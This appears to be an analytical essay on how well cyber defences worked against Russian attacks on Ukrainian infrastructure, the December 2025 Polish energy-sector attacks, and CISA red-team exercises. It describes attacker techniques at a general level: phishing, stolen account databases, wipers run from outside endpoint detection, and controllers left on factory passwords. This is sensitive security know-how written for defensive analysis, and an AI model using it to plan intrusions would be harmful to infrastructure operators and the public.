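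Hackers attacked the state railway company, Ukrzaliznytsia, on March 23, 2025. According to SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations*, Sandworm used malware built for this attack and tailored to the company's systems, which suggests that it had studied them beforehand. Online ticket sales stopped for several days and long queues formed at stations, but the trains ran on schedule, according to *War in Ukraine's cyberspace* by RIA, Estonia's information security agency.

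SSSCIP presents this as a failure to disrupt train movements. The attack did fail if the hackers tried to stop the trains and defenders or separate systems prevented them, but it succeeded if they wanted only to disrupt ticketing and frighten passengers. Neither agency gives details of how the damage was confined to ticketing and other services, so it's unclear whether the credit belongs to monitoring, the layout of the network or the railway's ability to sell tickets on paper.

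The attacks officials have described from 2026 are smaller. The SBU (or SSU) reports a three-hour flood of traffic against a national television channel's website, at up to 200,000 requests a minute, but the site stayed up. The attack required no intrusion, so it has little bearing on how well defenders find intruders.

### What the official counts show

CERT-UA also publishes counts of the incidents it handles, sorted by severity. They show a rising total and a falling number of serious cases.

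| Period | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1 | 10 | 2,454 | 110 | 2,575 |
| January–June 2025 | 1 | 6 | 2,944 | 67 | 3,018 |
| July–December 2025 | 0 | 5 | 2,895 | 9 | 2,909 |
| January–June 2026 | – | – | – | – | 3,309 |

The full-year total rose by 37%, from 4,315 in 2024 to 5,927 in 2025, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026). *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026), a news item in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, gives the total for the first half of 2026 but no severity figures. Press coverage of CERT-UA's later report on the same six months breaks the incidents down by type, not severity, so it doesn't show whether the run without critical incidents continued.

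The total number of incidents is a poor measure of how well the defence is working. SSSCIP says that it keeps getting better at detecting infections and that attacks are intensifying, and either would raise the count. The number of serious incidents is more useful because critical incidents are hard to overlook. Critical and high-severity incidents together fell from 11 to seven, then to five.

These numbers are small, though, and chance could explain the declines. If serious incidents occurred at random and at a constant rate, 16 of them split between the first and last of these half-years would show a fall at least as large as the one from 11 to five about 10% of the time. The zero is even weaker evidence, because a country averaging one critical incident every six months would have none in about 37% of half-years. RIA describes 2025 as the first year since the invasion without a cyberattack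 of major societal impact, but warns against drawing far-reaching conclusions because serious attacks take long and well-hidden preparation.

The two agencies also appear to use different thresholds for severity, so a defence can look better or worse depending on whose threshold one uses. CERT-UA counted one critical incident in early 2025, very probably the railway attack, while RIA did not consider that attack's impact on society major.

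The data omit many attacks on Ukraine's security and defence sector, where the most determined attackers are likely to be. SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, which covers the second half of 2025, records fewer attacks on the sector but cautions that this "does not accurately reflect the situation". Military units handle many of these incidents themselves, so CERT-UA does not count them.

CERT-UA also saw intruders return to systems they had breached before, apparently to check whether old passwords still worked or old flaws remained open. Some of these attempts succeeded because the organisation had restored its services without removing the original cause of the breach. In late 2025, after a period of quick thefts, attackers also put more effort into keeping their access. A capable attacker may therefore already know a network well, and be able to enter it again, after defenders have declared it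 clean.

Infections, in which attackers get malware running on a machine, fell from 21% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to 15% a year later, according to InternetUA's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026). Given the total number of incidents, these shares imply that infections fell from about 630 to about 500. But the share of incidents in which attackers compromised a whole system rose from 2.7% to 4.5%, or from about 80 cases to about 150.

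### What the defenders did

Round-the-clock monitoring is a large part of Ukraine's defence. The State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System* describes network traffic sensors at public bodies and endpoint detection on their computers. By the end of 2025 the system covered more than 46,500 workstations and servers. That year the centre's analysts processed 17,300 security events and reported 730 incidents.

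People can handle that workload, which suggests that software removes most of the harmless activity before an analyst sees it. About one event in 24 was an incident, far more than the one in 100 in the earlier base-rate example. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many hostile events the software also removed.

Coverage has since grown to 81,000 machines (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Під постійним контролем Державного центру кіберзахисту наразі перебуває 81 тис. робочих станцій*, 2026). Yet the centre handled only 248 incidents in the first half of 2026, about a third fewer than its average half-year in 2025 (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів*, 2026). The newly protected machines may be safer, but intruders may also have become better at avoiding the sensors, or the centre may have changed what it counts.

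The State Cyber Protection Centre gives much of the credit to barriers, even though it runs the monitoring. It says the vast majority of the attackers' methods of entry lose their effectiveness when staff use accounts without administrator powers on computers with basic security settings.

Faster responses have also helped. SSSCIP writes that servers controlling malware are now blocked within a few hours of discovery. Attackers responded by using programs that copy files immediately and don't try to stay on the system, a tactic SSSCIP calls "Steal & Go". When attackers hid behind ordinary file-sharing services, the services usually removed the malicious material within hours, but SSSCIP admits that attackers had often achieved their objectives by then. Defenders who respond within hours have noticed the attack and perhaps contained it, but they haven't stopped a spy who needs only ten minutes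 from achieving the objective.

Monitoring seems to have worked best alongside other measures. After Sandworm broke into one critical facility, responders reset the passwords, which kept the attackers out, and then watched for anyone trying the old ones. They saw failed logins from addresses inside Ukraine and traced them to hijacked network devices that Sandworm was using as relays. Traffic through those devices led them to more of the attackers' equipment and to possible further victims.

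Foreign governments and companies supplied much of the rest of Ukraine's cyber defence. An American military team searched Ukrainian networks for intruders in the weeks before the invasion. Microsoft, ESET and Mandiant provided software, investigators and intelligence. Ukraine now exchanges threat data with organisations in EU and NATO countries, according to a Ukrainian official cited by the Odessa Journal. A week before the invasion, parliament changed the law so that public bodies could move their data to commercial data centres abroad. Moving data abroad put it out of reach of missiles, and hackers who broke into the servers in a ministry's building would no longer find everything there.

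Hackers disabled the Viasat satellite network on the morning of the invasion, and SpaceX's Starlink soon replaced it for Ukrainian forces. In Breaking Defense's *Cyber lessons from Ukraine*, former White House official Jamil Jaffer pointed out that Viasat itself had not been particularly resilient. Governments and industry had paid a lot of money for another system that happened to be available.

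Finally, Ukrainian organisations became good at working through attacks and recovering from them. Engineers could run substations by hand, and the railway could sell tickets at a counter. A state report on early 2024 found that the IT sector recovered quickly and grew stronger after each incident, according to hi-tech.ua's *russian hackers began to attack Ukrainian combat monitoring and logistics systems*. This ability to recover limits what an attacker gains from going unnoticed, and it doesn't depend on detecting the intruder in advance.

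The war also made it hard for defenders to pay steady attention, and a capable attacker can choose to strike when they are distracted. Vitiuk recalled that when one ministry was under cyberattack, he tried to reach its administrator, who had left to get his family out of Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops occupied. In 2025 Sandworm carried out some of its operations during missile and drone barrages, which slowed the response and, in SSSCIP's view, improved the hackers' chances.

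### Missiles and spying as alternatives

Russian hackers did not cripple Ukraine at the start of the invasion, though many analysts had expected them to. The dispute over why is mainly about how much credit the defenders deserve. It is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same attacks on a similar country without Ukraine's monitoring. The attack on several Polish energy sites in December 2025 offers a better comparison.

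One explanation is that Russia had simpler ways to cause damage. Natalia Tkachuk, head of cyber security at Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, says Russia has come to see missiles as "a much easier way to destroy infrastructure", according to The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026). Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, likewise argued in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) that conventional weapons caused far more destruction than the hackers did.

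Attacks on internet providers allow a rough comparison between hacking and drone strikes. Hackers linked to Sandworm claimed to have breached eight local providers at once in the first half of 2025. In September 2026, drones hit two data centres in Kyiv and caused widespread outages at several providers, according to *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, září 2026* (2026) by the Czech aid organisation Team 4 Ukraine. The drone strikes did not require access to the providers' networks, and a security operations centre could not have stopped them.

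But the availability of missiles explains a low number of hacking attempts much better than a low rate of success. It doesn't explain why an attack that the hackers did attempt, such as the one in April 2022, fell short. Russia also had plenty of missiles when its hackers attacked Kyivstar, the registers and the railways, so it evidently still thought sabotage by hacking was worth the effort.

Another possibility is that the hackers changed their goal. Oleksandr Potii, the head of SSSCIP, told The Record that attackers now seem more interested in mapping energy facilities, following repair crews and learning how fast the grid recovers than in causing immediate outages. Tkachuk said that intrusions help to aim missile attacks beforehand and to judge the damage afterwards. Ukrainian officials had described a similar shift towards hidden access in the first half of 2024.

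If they are right, the fall in critical incidents partly reflects a change in what Russia wants. A spy who stays hidden in a power company for a year and helps to aim a missile fully achieves the objective without adding a critical incident to CERT-UA's statistics. Potii himself said that the threat had not diminished even though there were fewer major incidents. It is notable that he volunteered this, because it weakens his agency's best figures.

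Poor preparation may also have contributed, at least early on. Vitiuk said that Russia hoped for a quick victory and so used most of its best tools just before the invasion. This fits Mandiant's observation that attacks never again reached the intensity of January to April 2022. Bateman named three main constraints on the Russians: too few skilled hackers for a war of this size, weaknesses in Russian institutions outside the cyber units, and an exceptional defensive effort by Ukraine and its partners. He saw no need to choose between Russian failings and Ukrainian strength as explanations, and there is little reason to do so on the evidence.

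### Whether sabotage by hacking is hard anyway

Maschmeyer's explanation would apply even if Russia had planned well and Ukraine had defended badly. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) sets out in full his trade-off between an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects and the hackers' control over them. Hackers depend on systems that others designed and can change, so they need time to learn how those systems work. If they hurry, they understand less and either achieve less or lose control. If they aim for a larger effect, they have to reach more systems, or more sensitive ones, which takes longer and makes discovery or an accident more likely.

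He tested the theory on earlier Russian operations in Ukraine. The 2015 attackers kept good control but needed many months to produce a blackout of a few hours. The 2016 attackers tried for a greater effect and made mistakes. In June 2017 the GRU released NotPetya, a wiper that spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It was fast and very damaging, but its makers lost control of it. It spread worldwide, hitting companies in Russia too, and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

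Later cases fit the theory less well. The Kyivstar attack was both intense and well controlled, which the theory allows because the hackers took their time. The October 2022 attack is harder to explain, because Mandiant thought that Sandworm might have developed the part aimed at the substation in as little as two months, relying mostly on functions already present in the control system. If attackers can get faster without losing effect or control, the trade-off has weakened.

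The theory is also partly compatible with the view that vigilance matters, because one reason hackers have to go slowly is that someone might see them. David Fahrenkrug, who teaches cyber warfare at Georgetown University, compared them to a submarine that becomes vulnerable once it attacks and reveals its position. If nobody were watching, hackers could explore a network quickly and carelessly. Monitoring may therefore slow attackers it never catches, an effect that would not appear in incident counts.

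Slow attacks should give defenders many chances to detect them, but in the known Ukrainian cases defenders mostly missed those chances. The hackers spent six months or more inside the power distributors in 2015, about four months at the power organisation in 2022, more than six at Kyivstar and around nine at the Lviv heating company. Successful attacks over-represent intruders who stayed hidden, but Maschmeyer's trilemma still seems to explain the small number of large attacks at least as well as detection does.

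### How far outside help and official accounts distort the picture

Microsoft is the leading advocate of the view that the defenders won. In *Defending Ukraine* (2022), it argued that better threat intelligence and endpoint detection had helped Ukraine withstand a high percentage of destructive Russian attacks. Microsoft was well placed to know because its software runs on much of the Ukrainian government's equipment, but it also sells the products it praised. Its percentage is probably too high because it excludes attacks that Microsoft didn't detect.

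Even if Microsoft is right, few other defenders could expect so much help. Companies gave Ukraine products and specialists free of charge, and allied governments shared intelligence that they would not normally give to a utility. Vitiuk called this support essential, but put Ukraine's will to win first and also credited its experience of fighting Russian hackers since 2014. Outside help doesn't count against the value of monitoring, because a foreign analyst who spots an intruder is also monitoring. But it does limit how far the result extends, since an ordinary company with its own small security team should not expect to do as well as a country with this much outside help.

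The help has not reduced the number of attacks either. Microsoft's 2026 report ranks Ukraine third in the world for cyberattacks, after the United States and Israel (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel*). Ukraine ranked fifth a year earlier.

Most of the evidence comes from people with reasons to report success. Ukrainian officials need to reassure the public, deny Russia useful information and show donors that their money is helping. The SSU says it has "neutralised" more than 16,000 cyberattacks and critical incidents since February 2022, whereas CERT-UA recorded two critical incidents in the 18 months to the end of 2025. The SSU's figure must include many lesser attacks, and it gives no information about the attacks that got through.

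SSSCIP makes a more basic error when it reasons that if it knows about an infection, it must have neutralised it in time. The administrators in CISA's red-team exercise also knew that something was wrong on their network, but the red team carried on. Online channels that used to boast of Sandworm's attacks have fallen almost silent, and SSSCIP thinks this is because most attacks now fail. That inference is better but not conclusive, because hackers who had turned to spying would also stop boasting.

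Officials sometimes publish unflattering facts. Vitiuk revealed how long the hackers had been inside Kyivstar, and CERT-UA admits that attackers have returned to networks after a clean-up. These admissions are more credible than the success figures because they bring the speaker no obvious advantage. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Martelle, a researcher at the National Security Archive in Washington, compared studying the war in 2023 to studying the Second World War in 1943, when the Allies' codebreaking was still secret. Later disclosures could improve the defenders' record as well as worsen it, since a government that is secretly reading its attackers' messages has good reason not to reveal the attacks it stopped.

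The best evidence so far that vigilance works comes from the foiled attack of April 2022, the discovery of intruders at some 20 facilities in March 2024, and a smaller case from 2025 in which the SSU says it detected hackers at a television group before they could broadcast propaganda. In all three cases, the intruders had already gained access, and the evidence of what they would have done next comes mainly from the agencies that take credit for stopping them.

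## One attacker, several Polish energy sites

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on December 29, 2025 allow a rough comparison of how one attacker fared against different defences. During snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers struck a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and at least 30 wind and solar farms. In January 2026, CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, concluded that one attacker had carried out all the attacks it had found by then. It didn't describe the attack on the smaller plant until August, but the hackers in that attack had come in through one of the same wind farms.

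### The large plant

The large plant was the only site known to have had endpoint detection, and it had the earliest warnings. Between March and May 2025, an intruder reached a machine that staff used as a gateway to other systems, and from there reached the server that manages the organisation's accounts. The intruder worked mainly during office hours, taking screenshots and looking through files, mostly on machines whose names suggested industrial control.

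About a month after the intruder reached the account server, the endpoint detection software flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords. In the second half of July, the intruder copied the whole account database, which contains what an attacker needs to impersonate almost anyone in the organisation. CERT Polska doesn't say whether anyone read the alert, but if staff responded, they didn't prevent the theft. In the ten-step model, this attack has a reasonable alert rate and a response rate close to zero.

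Investigators found no further activity until late 2025. An intruder then logged in repeatedly through the plant's remote-access device, using several accounts without two-factor authentication. For some accounts, the device also stored passwords for internal machines, so a single login also gave access to those machines. The intruder used the same remote desktop program as the staff. The software again picked up some of this activity, including traces of the intruder's tools, and an antivirus program quarantined a file of captured login data. But the intruder stayed in the network, copied the account database again and added a firewall rule whose name imitated an existing one.

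On the morning of December 29, the attackers used the plant's system for managing computers to launch a wiper across the network. The antivirus program did not recognise it, but the endpoint detection software stopped it with decoy files, which trigger an alert and a block as soon as anything starts to alter them. By then the wiper was running on more than 100 machines. IOActive's *Lessons from the Polish Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a commentary by a security consultancy, points out that decoys work without knowledge of the particular wiper because they react when files are overwritten.

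The attackers changed the wiper and tried again that day. CERT Polska describes one further attempt, while ESET reports two and thinks its product interfered with all three versions. ESET has a commercial interest in this account, but CERT Polska also credits security software with blocking the wiper.

The block did not remove the attackers. The two rebuilt versions have creation times of 2:17 and 3:10 p.m. Polish time. Such timestamps are easy to forge, but CERT Polska thinks these fit the likely order of events. If the timestamps are accurate, the attackers could still launch programs on the plant's network in mid-afternoon, probably hours after the first block.

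The attackers also got around the block on at least one server. Endpoint detection runs inside a computer's operating system, so they worked from outside that system, where the software did not monitor them, and overwrote parts of the server's disks. CERT Polska found traces of permanent data destruction there.

### The smaller plant

The attackers entered the smaller plant through a private mobile data network that the regional grid company used to communicate with wind farms and power plants. The network let any connected device contact any other, although the industry treats such networks as secure, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers broke into a wind farm's firewall, moved to its mobile router and crossed the private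 network to a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It surveyed other organisations and found that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland.

To protect its own network, the grid company required all communication with a substation's controller to pass through a serial link, a simple connection that makes it harder to attack the company from a hacked substation. But it had set no rules for the mobile router's administration page, which the attackers could reach from the wind farm's network. The serial link did not protect the other sites that shared the mobile network.

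The attackers explored the plant's network from December 18 to 25. They tried twice, three days apart, to log in to its firewall. Both attempts failed, but they were already behind the firewall and looked elsewhere. On Sunday, December 21, they scanned the network. They started one part of the scan at the address of the main control system, which suggests that they already knew where it was. On Christmas Day they connected to three of the controllers that run the plant's equipment.

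Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* argues that monitoring could have given the defenders more than ten days to catch the attacker. Netresec teaches network forensics, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is stronger for a power plant than for an office. Machines in a control network tend to exchange the same few kinds of message, so a scan stands out and a detector should raise fewer false alarms. Investigators later found the scan in traffic logs, so at least some of the evidence had been recorded. But the defenders might not have acted on it, since the large plant did have alerts and they did not help.

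The attackers returned at about 5:30 a.m. on December 29. By around 7:00 they had stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, and the staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. At about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

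The staff recovered from the attack without knowing it was an attack. They could do this because the fault needed the same repair whatever its cause. But because they didn't know, the attackers stayed on the network until about 10:10 and could interfere with the repairs for more than two and a half hours. During the morning, the attackers also disabled ten pieces of network equipment, probably to slow the recovery.

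The plant reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. The staff's resets had erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had wrecked the device they had used to get in. One of the investigators' best sources was a log on the wind farm's mobile router. That log survived a factory reset only because the router ran old software. If the smaller plant had been the only target that day, the stoppage might well have been attributed to a contractor's error.

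### The wind and solar sites

Every wind and solar site had a firewall that also served as the login point for remote staff and did not require a second login factor. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several of them. Many of the sites had divided their networks into separate parts, but the firewall enforced that division. The attackers had taken over the firewall with full administrator powers, so the division gave little protection.

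Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why small sites are often weakly defended. They are numerous and built on tight budgets, they need remote access, and many are too small to fall under the rules for large power stations. Owners also tend to set them up the same way, so an attacker can repeat one method at many sites.

The attackers left warning signs here too. On December 8 they changed security settings on an operator's computer. On December 25 they scanned the network and tried to log in at every site that used one manufacturer's controllers. CERT Polska doesn't report that anyone reacted. The substations normally have no staff, and the mobile network operator held some of the most useful records of the attackers' movements, so no single site could have seen the whole campaign.

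On December 29 the attackers ruined the controllers that connect the sites to the grid company, mostly by logging in with factory passwords and then corrupting or deleting the controllers' software. The grid company could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating because they do not need that connection. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but that losing even all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

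Some of these sites also provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the whole case. The attackers ran the same wiper on operators' computers there as in their first attempt at the large plant; the two files differ only in a leftover text label. The wiper damaged data on computers that still had the default password. On computers with a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and did no damage, so changing the password protected those computers with little effort. At the large plant, the attackers had all the passwords they needed, but decoy files stopped the wiper after it had started.

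### What limited the damage

None of the sites kept the attackers out, and none is known to have expelled them before the damage began.

| Site | Kept out? | Noticed in time? | Contained? | Objective denied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large heat and power plant | No | By software, months earlier | No | Mostly: wiper halted, some server data destroyed |
| Smaller heat and power plant | No | No | No | Partly: turbine stopped, heating continued |
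| About 30 wind and solar sites | No | No | Rarely: some operators' computers escaped | Partly: equipment ruined, generation continued |

People watching for intruders contributed very little to the last column. The large plant's software detected the intruder months in advance, but the intruder still took the account database, and later either the same intruder or another one returned. The smaller plant's operators were attentive and quick, but they were watching the turbine and would have restarted it just as quickly after a real mistake by a contractor. This is evidence for the value of staff who know their plant and keep good backups, but only indirect evidence for the value of vigilance against attackers.

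The automatic block is the best evidence for monitoring. It stopped a program that the antivirus software had missed, and it kept working when the attackers changed the program. It also needed no decision from an analyst, who would probably have been too slow to respond while the program was overwriting files on 100 machines. But the block came at the last possible step, when the attackers already controlled almost everything else, and it did not cover the server disks. An attacker who knew which files were decoys could presumably avoid them.

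The grid's design was the main reason the attack on the wind and solar sites did not disrupt supply. The sites could generate power without the equipment the attackers destroyed, and the grid could spare the output of all 30 sites. Both are structural barriers that might fail against a larger attack. Dragos warns that attackers with similar access to more sites, or better knowledge of how each is set up, could disrupt supply.

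It is harder to say how much harm the defences prevented, because the attackers' aims are uncertain. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, but CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to the large plant's heating customers. ESET found nothing in the wiper that targeted industrial equipment. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that the wiper was aimed at office systems that would have helped with recovery from an outage. Without the block, the plant would have lost a lot of data, but it is unclear whether its customers would have lost their heating.

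The attackers wrecked controllers at dozens of sites and cut the grid company off from its wind farms. If that was their aim, they succeeded. They also stopped a turbine. The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) was right to announce in mid-January that there had been no blackout, but wrong to say there had been no "other negative consequences".

The damage was limited partly because the attackers made mistakes. At the smaller plant, they failed to reach some of the motor drives because they tried the wrong port. At the wind and solar sites, their partly automated attack worked through the devices in order, and when it failed on one, it skipped the rest of that part of the network. A better-prepared attacker would probably have done more damage against the same defences.

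### Whether it was one attacker

Investigators have disagreed about who the attackers were. CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The group had long taken an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. ESET, with medium confidence, and Dragos, with moderate confidence, instead attributed the attacks to the GRU's Sandworm. ESET's reasons included the choice of target, the wiper's resemblance to one used in Ukraine, and the way the attackers spread it. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to settle the question.

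In July 2026 Britain and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. This supports the earlier work of CERT Polska, which had matched the equipment to a group linked to the FSB, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* refers to sabotage against heat and power "plants", but CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. Neither the British nor the EU statement includes the evidence for its attribution, and Vladimir Putin has called such European accusations baseless.

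Both accounts could be partly right. ESET attributes only the wiping stage to Sandworm and suggests that another group may have broken in first and handed over the access, which ESET saw happen in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska found that equipment matching Static Tundra's was also used to deploy the wiper and damage the server disks. If there was a handover, Sandworm must also have taken over the other group's equipment or worked alongside that group.

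Comparing the defences depends less on who the attackers were than on whether the same people attacked every site. The shared equipment, identical wiper and common date make a single campaign very likely. But that campaign could have involved several teams, and a team that specialised in office networks might have been more or less skilled than one that specialised in controllers. Some of the difference between sites would then reflect the attackers' skill rather than the defences.

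CERT Polska also could not confirm that the intruder at the large plant in spring and summer was the one who attacked in late 2025. It leans towards a single attacker because the first intruder studied the industrial systems, stole the account database and then did nothing more, as someone preparing for a later attack might. In that case the attacker had access for at least 273 days, more than twice Mandiant's median for espionage. If there were two, the saboteurs may have been inside for only weeks, and the spring alerts concerned a spy who took what they wanted and left. The plant failed to stop the intruder in either case, but it had nine months to prevent the sabotage only if there was a single attacker.

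The comparison also has fewer independent cases than sites. The wind and solar farms shared the same weaknesses, so their 30 results provide little more evidence than one would. The farms also differed from the heat plants in more than their defences. A typical substation has no staff on site, and endpoint detection made for office computers would not run on most of the controllers that the attackers destroyed there.

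An attack on a manufacturing company the same day does little to fill this gap. The attackers spread a wiper through the company's office network by the same method as at the large plant, but CERT Polska describes the company as an opportunistic target. The wiper was also a different one, probably written largely by a language model, and the published account omits how much data it destroyed.

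## What red team exercises have found

Investigators in Poland still cannot say how many intruders entered the large plant, or how many of their steps the defenders could have caught. Exercises avoid this problem because the red team records everything it does. Covert tests of airport screeners avoid it too, because the testers know what they carried through.

CISA has published detailed accounts of three exercises in which its red team imitated a skilled attacker on a working network. Two targets were critical infrastructure operators that had asked for the test. The third was the federal agency that CISA attacked in 2023 without warning its defenders. In each organisation a few people, whom CISA calls trusted agents, knew about the exercise and stayed in touch with the red team.

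| Target | Kept out? | Noticed? | Contained? | Objective denied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | No | No | No | Partly: a second login factor blocked one sensitive system, and time ran out on another |
| Federal agency, 2023 | No | By some administrators, but not the security staff | No | No |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | No | Yes, after a warning, in part of the network | Partly: the team fell back to four machines | Partly: it reached some sensitive systems but not the operational technology |

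### Strong barriers and almost no watching

The first exercise lasted three months in 2022. According to CISA (2023), the target had "a mature cyber posture". It tested its own defences regularly and paid for improvements based on the results. The red team examined more than three million of the target's internet addresses and found no easy way in.

The team emailed employees instead. It built rapport with some of them, then invited them to an online meeting where clicking a button installed the team's software. Two of the first seven targets fell for this, a much higher rate than the 1% of employees in the earlier example. At two in seven, an attacker who writes to only seven people gets in about 90% of the time.

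From there the team took over a central server that handles logins, moved between sites and gained full control of workstations through the system that administrators use to manage them. Its goal was to reach two sensitive servers, and it got as far as three workstations used to work with them. A request for a second login factor stopped the team at one server. The team had a plan for reaching the other that CISA considered viable, but this part of the exercise ended before the team could carry it out. The team also had no time to look for a way around the login request, so although the request delayed the team, the exercise doesn't show that it would have kept a skilled attacker out.

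The team saw no sign during this time that anyone had noticed it. CISA lists ten kinds of activity that gave the defenders a chance to detect it, including odd use of accounts and unusual traffic to the internet.

The team then stopped hiding and carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. It sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts and created new accounts with the highest privileges. CISA reported no reaction to any of these. CISA says in its summary that the organisation failed to detect the team even at this stage, but it lists reactions to three of the 13 actions in its detailed results. Defenders isolated one machine and sent it for forensic examination after the team used it to collect data on the organisation's accounts and computers. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees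 reported a simulated ransomware attack.

Isolating that machine was the only response that came close to acting on an alert, as defined in the ten-step model. If defenders stop one step in 13, an attacker who needs ten steps escapes about 45% of the time. A careful attacker would do better, because the team meant these 13 actions to be noticed and had already taken many quieter steps without any response.

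Scheduled password resets can also fail. The organisation apparently required users to choose a new password every 60 days. The team recorded one user's keystrokes during a change, and only the last character was different, so an intruder who knew the old password could have guessed the new one. At one site, nobody had changed the password of a central account for more than ten years, and the team used that account to forge logins for other users. Resetting that password would probably have hindered the team much more than all the routine changes did.

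Most of the organisation's strengths were barriers to attackers. Besides the clean perimeter and the second login factor, it had strong passwords on its software's accounts, and the team failed to crack any of the 610 it obtained. CISA put insufficient monitoring first among the organisation's problems, so the exercise is weak evidence about what good monitoring can achieve. It is better evidence that a reputation for good security may be a poor guide to how well an organisation detects intruders.

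### Five months inside a federal agency

The federal agency did worse. Its monitoring didn't flag eight gigabytes of continuous traffic that a faulty red team tool produced in one afternoon. The team reached the agency's most sensitive servers, then used the agency's links with its partners to get into another organisation's network. After meeting its main goals, the team imitated less sophisticated attackers to attract attention. After about five months, it stopped waiting to be noticed and told the security operations centre that it was there.

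Five months is somewhat longer than Mandiant's median for espionage. A real intruder might have stayed even longer, since the attackers ended the exercise themselves.

Soon after breaking in, the red team told the trusted agents about the unpatched web server it had used. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never examined the affected servers thoroughly. CISA believes a proper examination would have found traces of the team and should have led to a full response.

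The defenders struggled partly because they looked for particular tools instead of suspicious behaviour. They were used to catching the agency's own red teams, whose methods they knew, and a new red team with different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. When they found one of the team's programs, they wrote a rule that uncovered several similar programs but none from the other six families of tools the team was using.

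The red team could also watch the defenders. Staff discussed their investigations using accounts on a system the team controlled, and they collected evidence on machines where the team could watch them. The team could also read some of the detection rules, including the exceptions, so it knew where it could safely put its files. Defenders therefore face a counterpart to the intruder's dilemma, because they leave traces too, and a capable attacker who finds those traces can move before the defenders are ready to act.

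The exercise then continued for about three months as a joint effort. The red team met the agency's security staff and administrators every week, but withheld details such as file names so that they would have to find their own ways to detect the team. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster to known techniques and created behaviour-based rules that revealed methods they had previously missed. Staff began reading endpoint detection alerts daily, which let them spot new attempts to move between machines. The agency also repaired firewalls that had been accidentally disabled or misconfigured, rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and removed more than 30% of the accounts that its software used.

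This is the closest any of the three exercises comes to testing vigilance before and after an improvement. In the ten-step model, staff who begin reading their alerts raise the chance of a response. But the defenders now knew an intruder was present and could question the intruder once a week. CISA doesn't say how they would have done against a new attacker six months later.

### Defenders with a warning

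*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA published in November 2024, describes an exercise of about three months at another infrastructure operator, where the defenders had some successes. The red team began by sending tailored emails to 13 people, one of whom ran two malicious files. A protection that the team hadn't known about stopped both. The organisation's endpoint detection software also raised an alert about the attempt, but nobody read it.

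The team then found a backdoor into a web server, probably left by an outsider who had tested the organisation's security. The security staff had told management that the server's software was dangerously out of date, but management accepted the risk. The staff later placed a protective filter in front of the server, but set it only to monitor traffic, so it could raise alerts but not block anything.

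CISA considered the weakness so serious that it formally notified the organisation while the exercise was still running, which gave the defenders a specific place to start looking. They took the affected website off the internet, although they left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, until it had a foothold on only four machines. They analysed records of network traffic and noticed that someone was using a powerful administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. The team had to spend time rebuilding its position, which delayed its access to many of the sensitive systems.

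The red team still reached some of them. About two weeks after entering, it took over a central login server on the Windows side of the network and could then move to almost any Windows machine. The defenders noticed little of this. The team also stayed undetected for months on some old machines that had no endpoint detection.

Eventually the red team and the trusted agents told the defenders to stand down, after which they could report what they saw but not block it. Nobody knows whether the defenders would have removed the red team completely. They had left an important management server running because shutting it down would have taken hundreds of other systems offline. CISA says they would have had to shut it down in a real attack.

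The team searched for a path to the network that held the operational technology and didn't find one. It did reach a database of readings from this equipment, which the organisation used in making decisions, and could have tampered with the data. It also opened a screen for monitoring the system's status and alarms, but had too little time left to explore it. The separation between the networks kept the team away from the equipment without anyone having to notice an attack. But an attacker who can falsify readings might still cause some of the damage by misleading operators.

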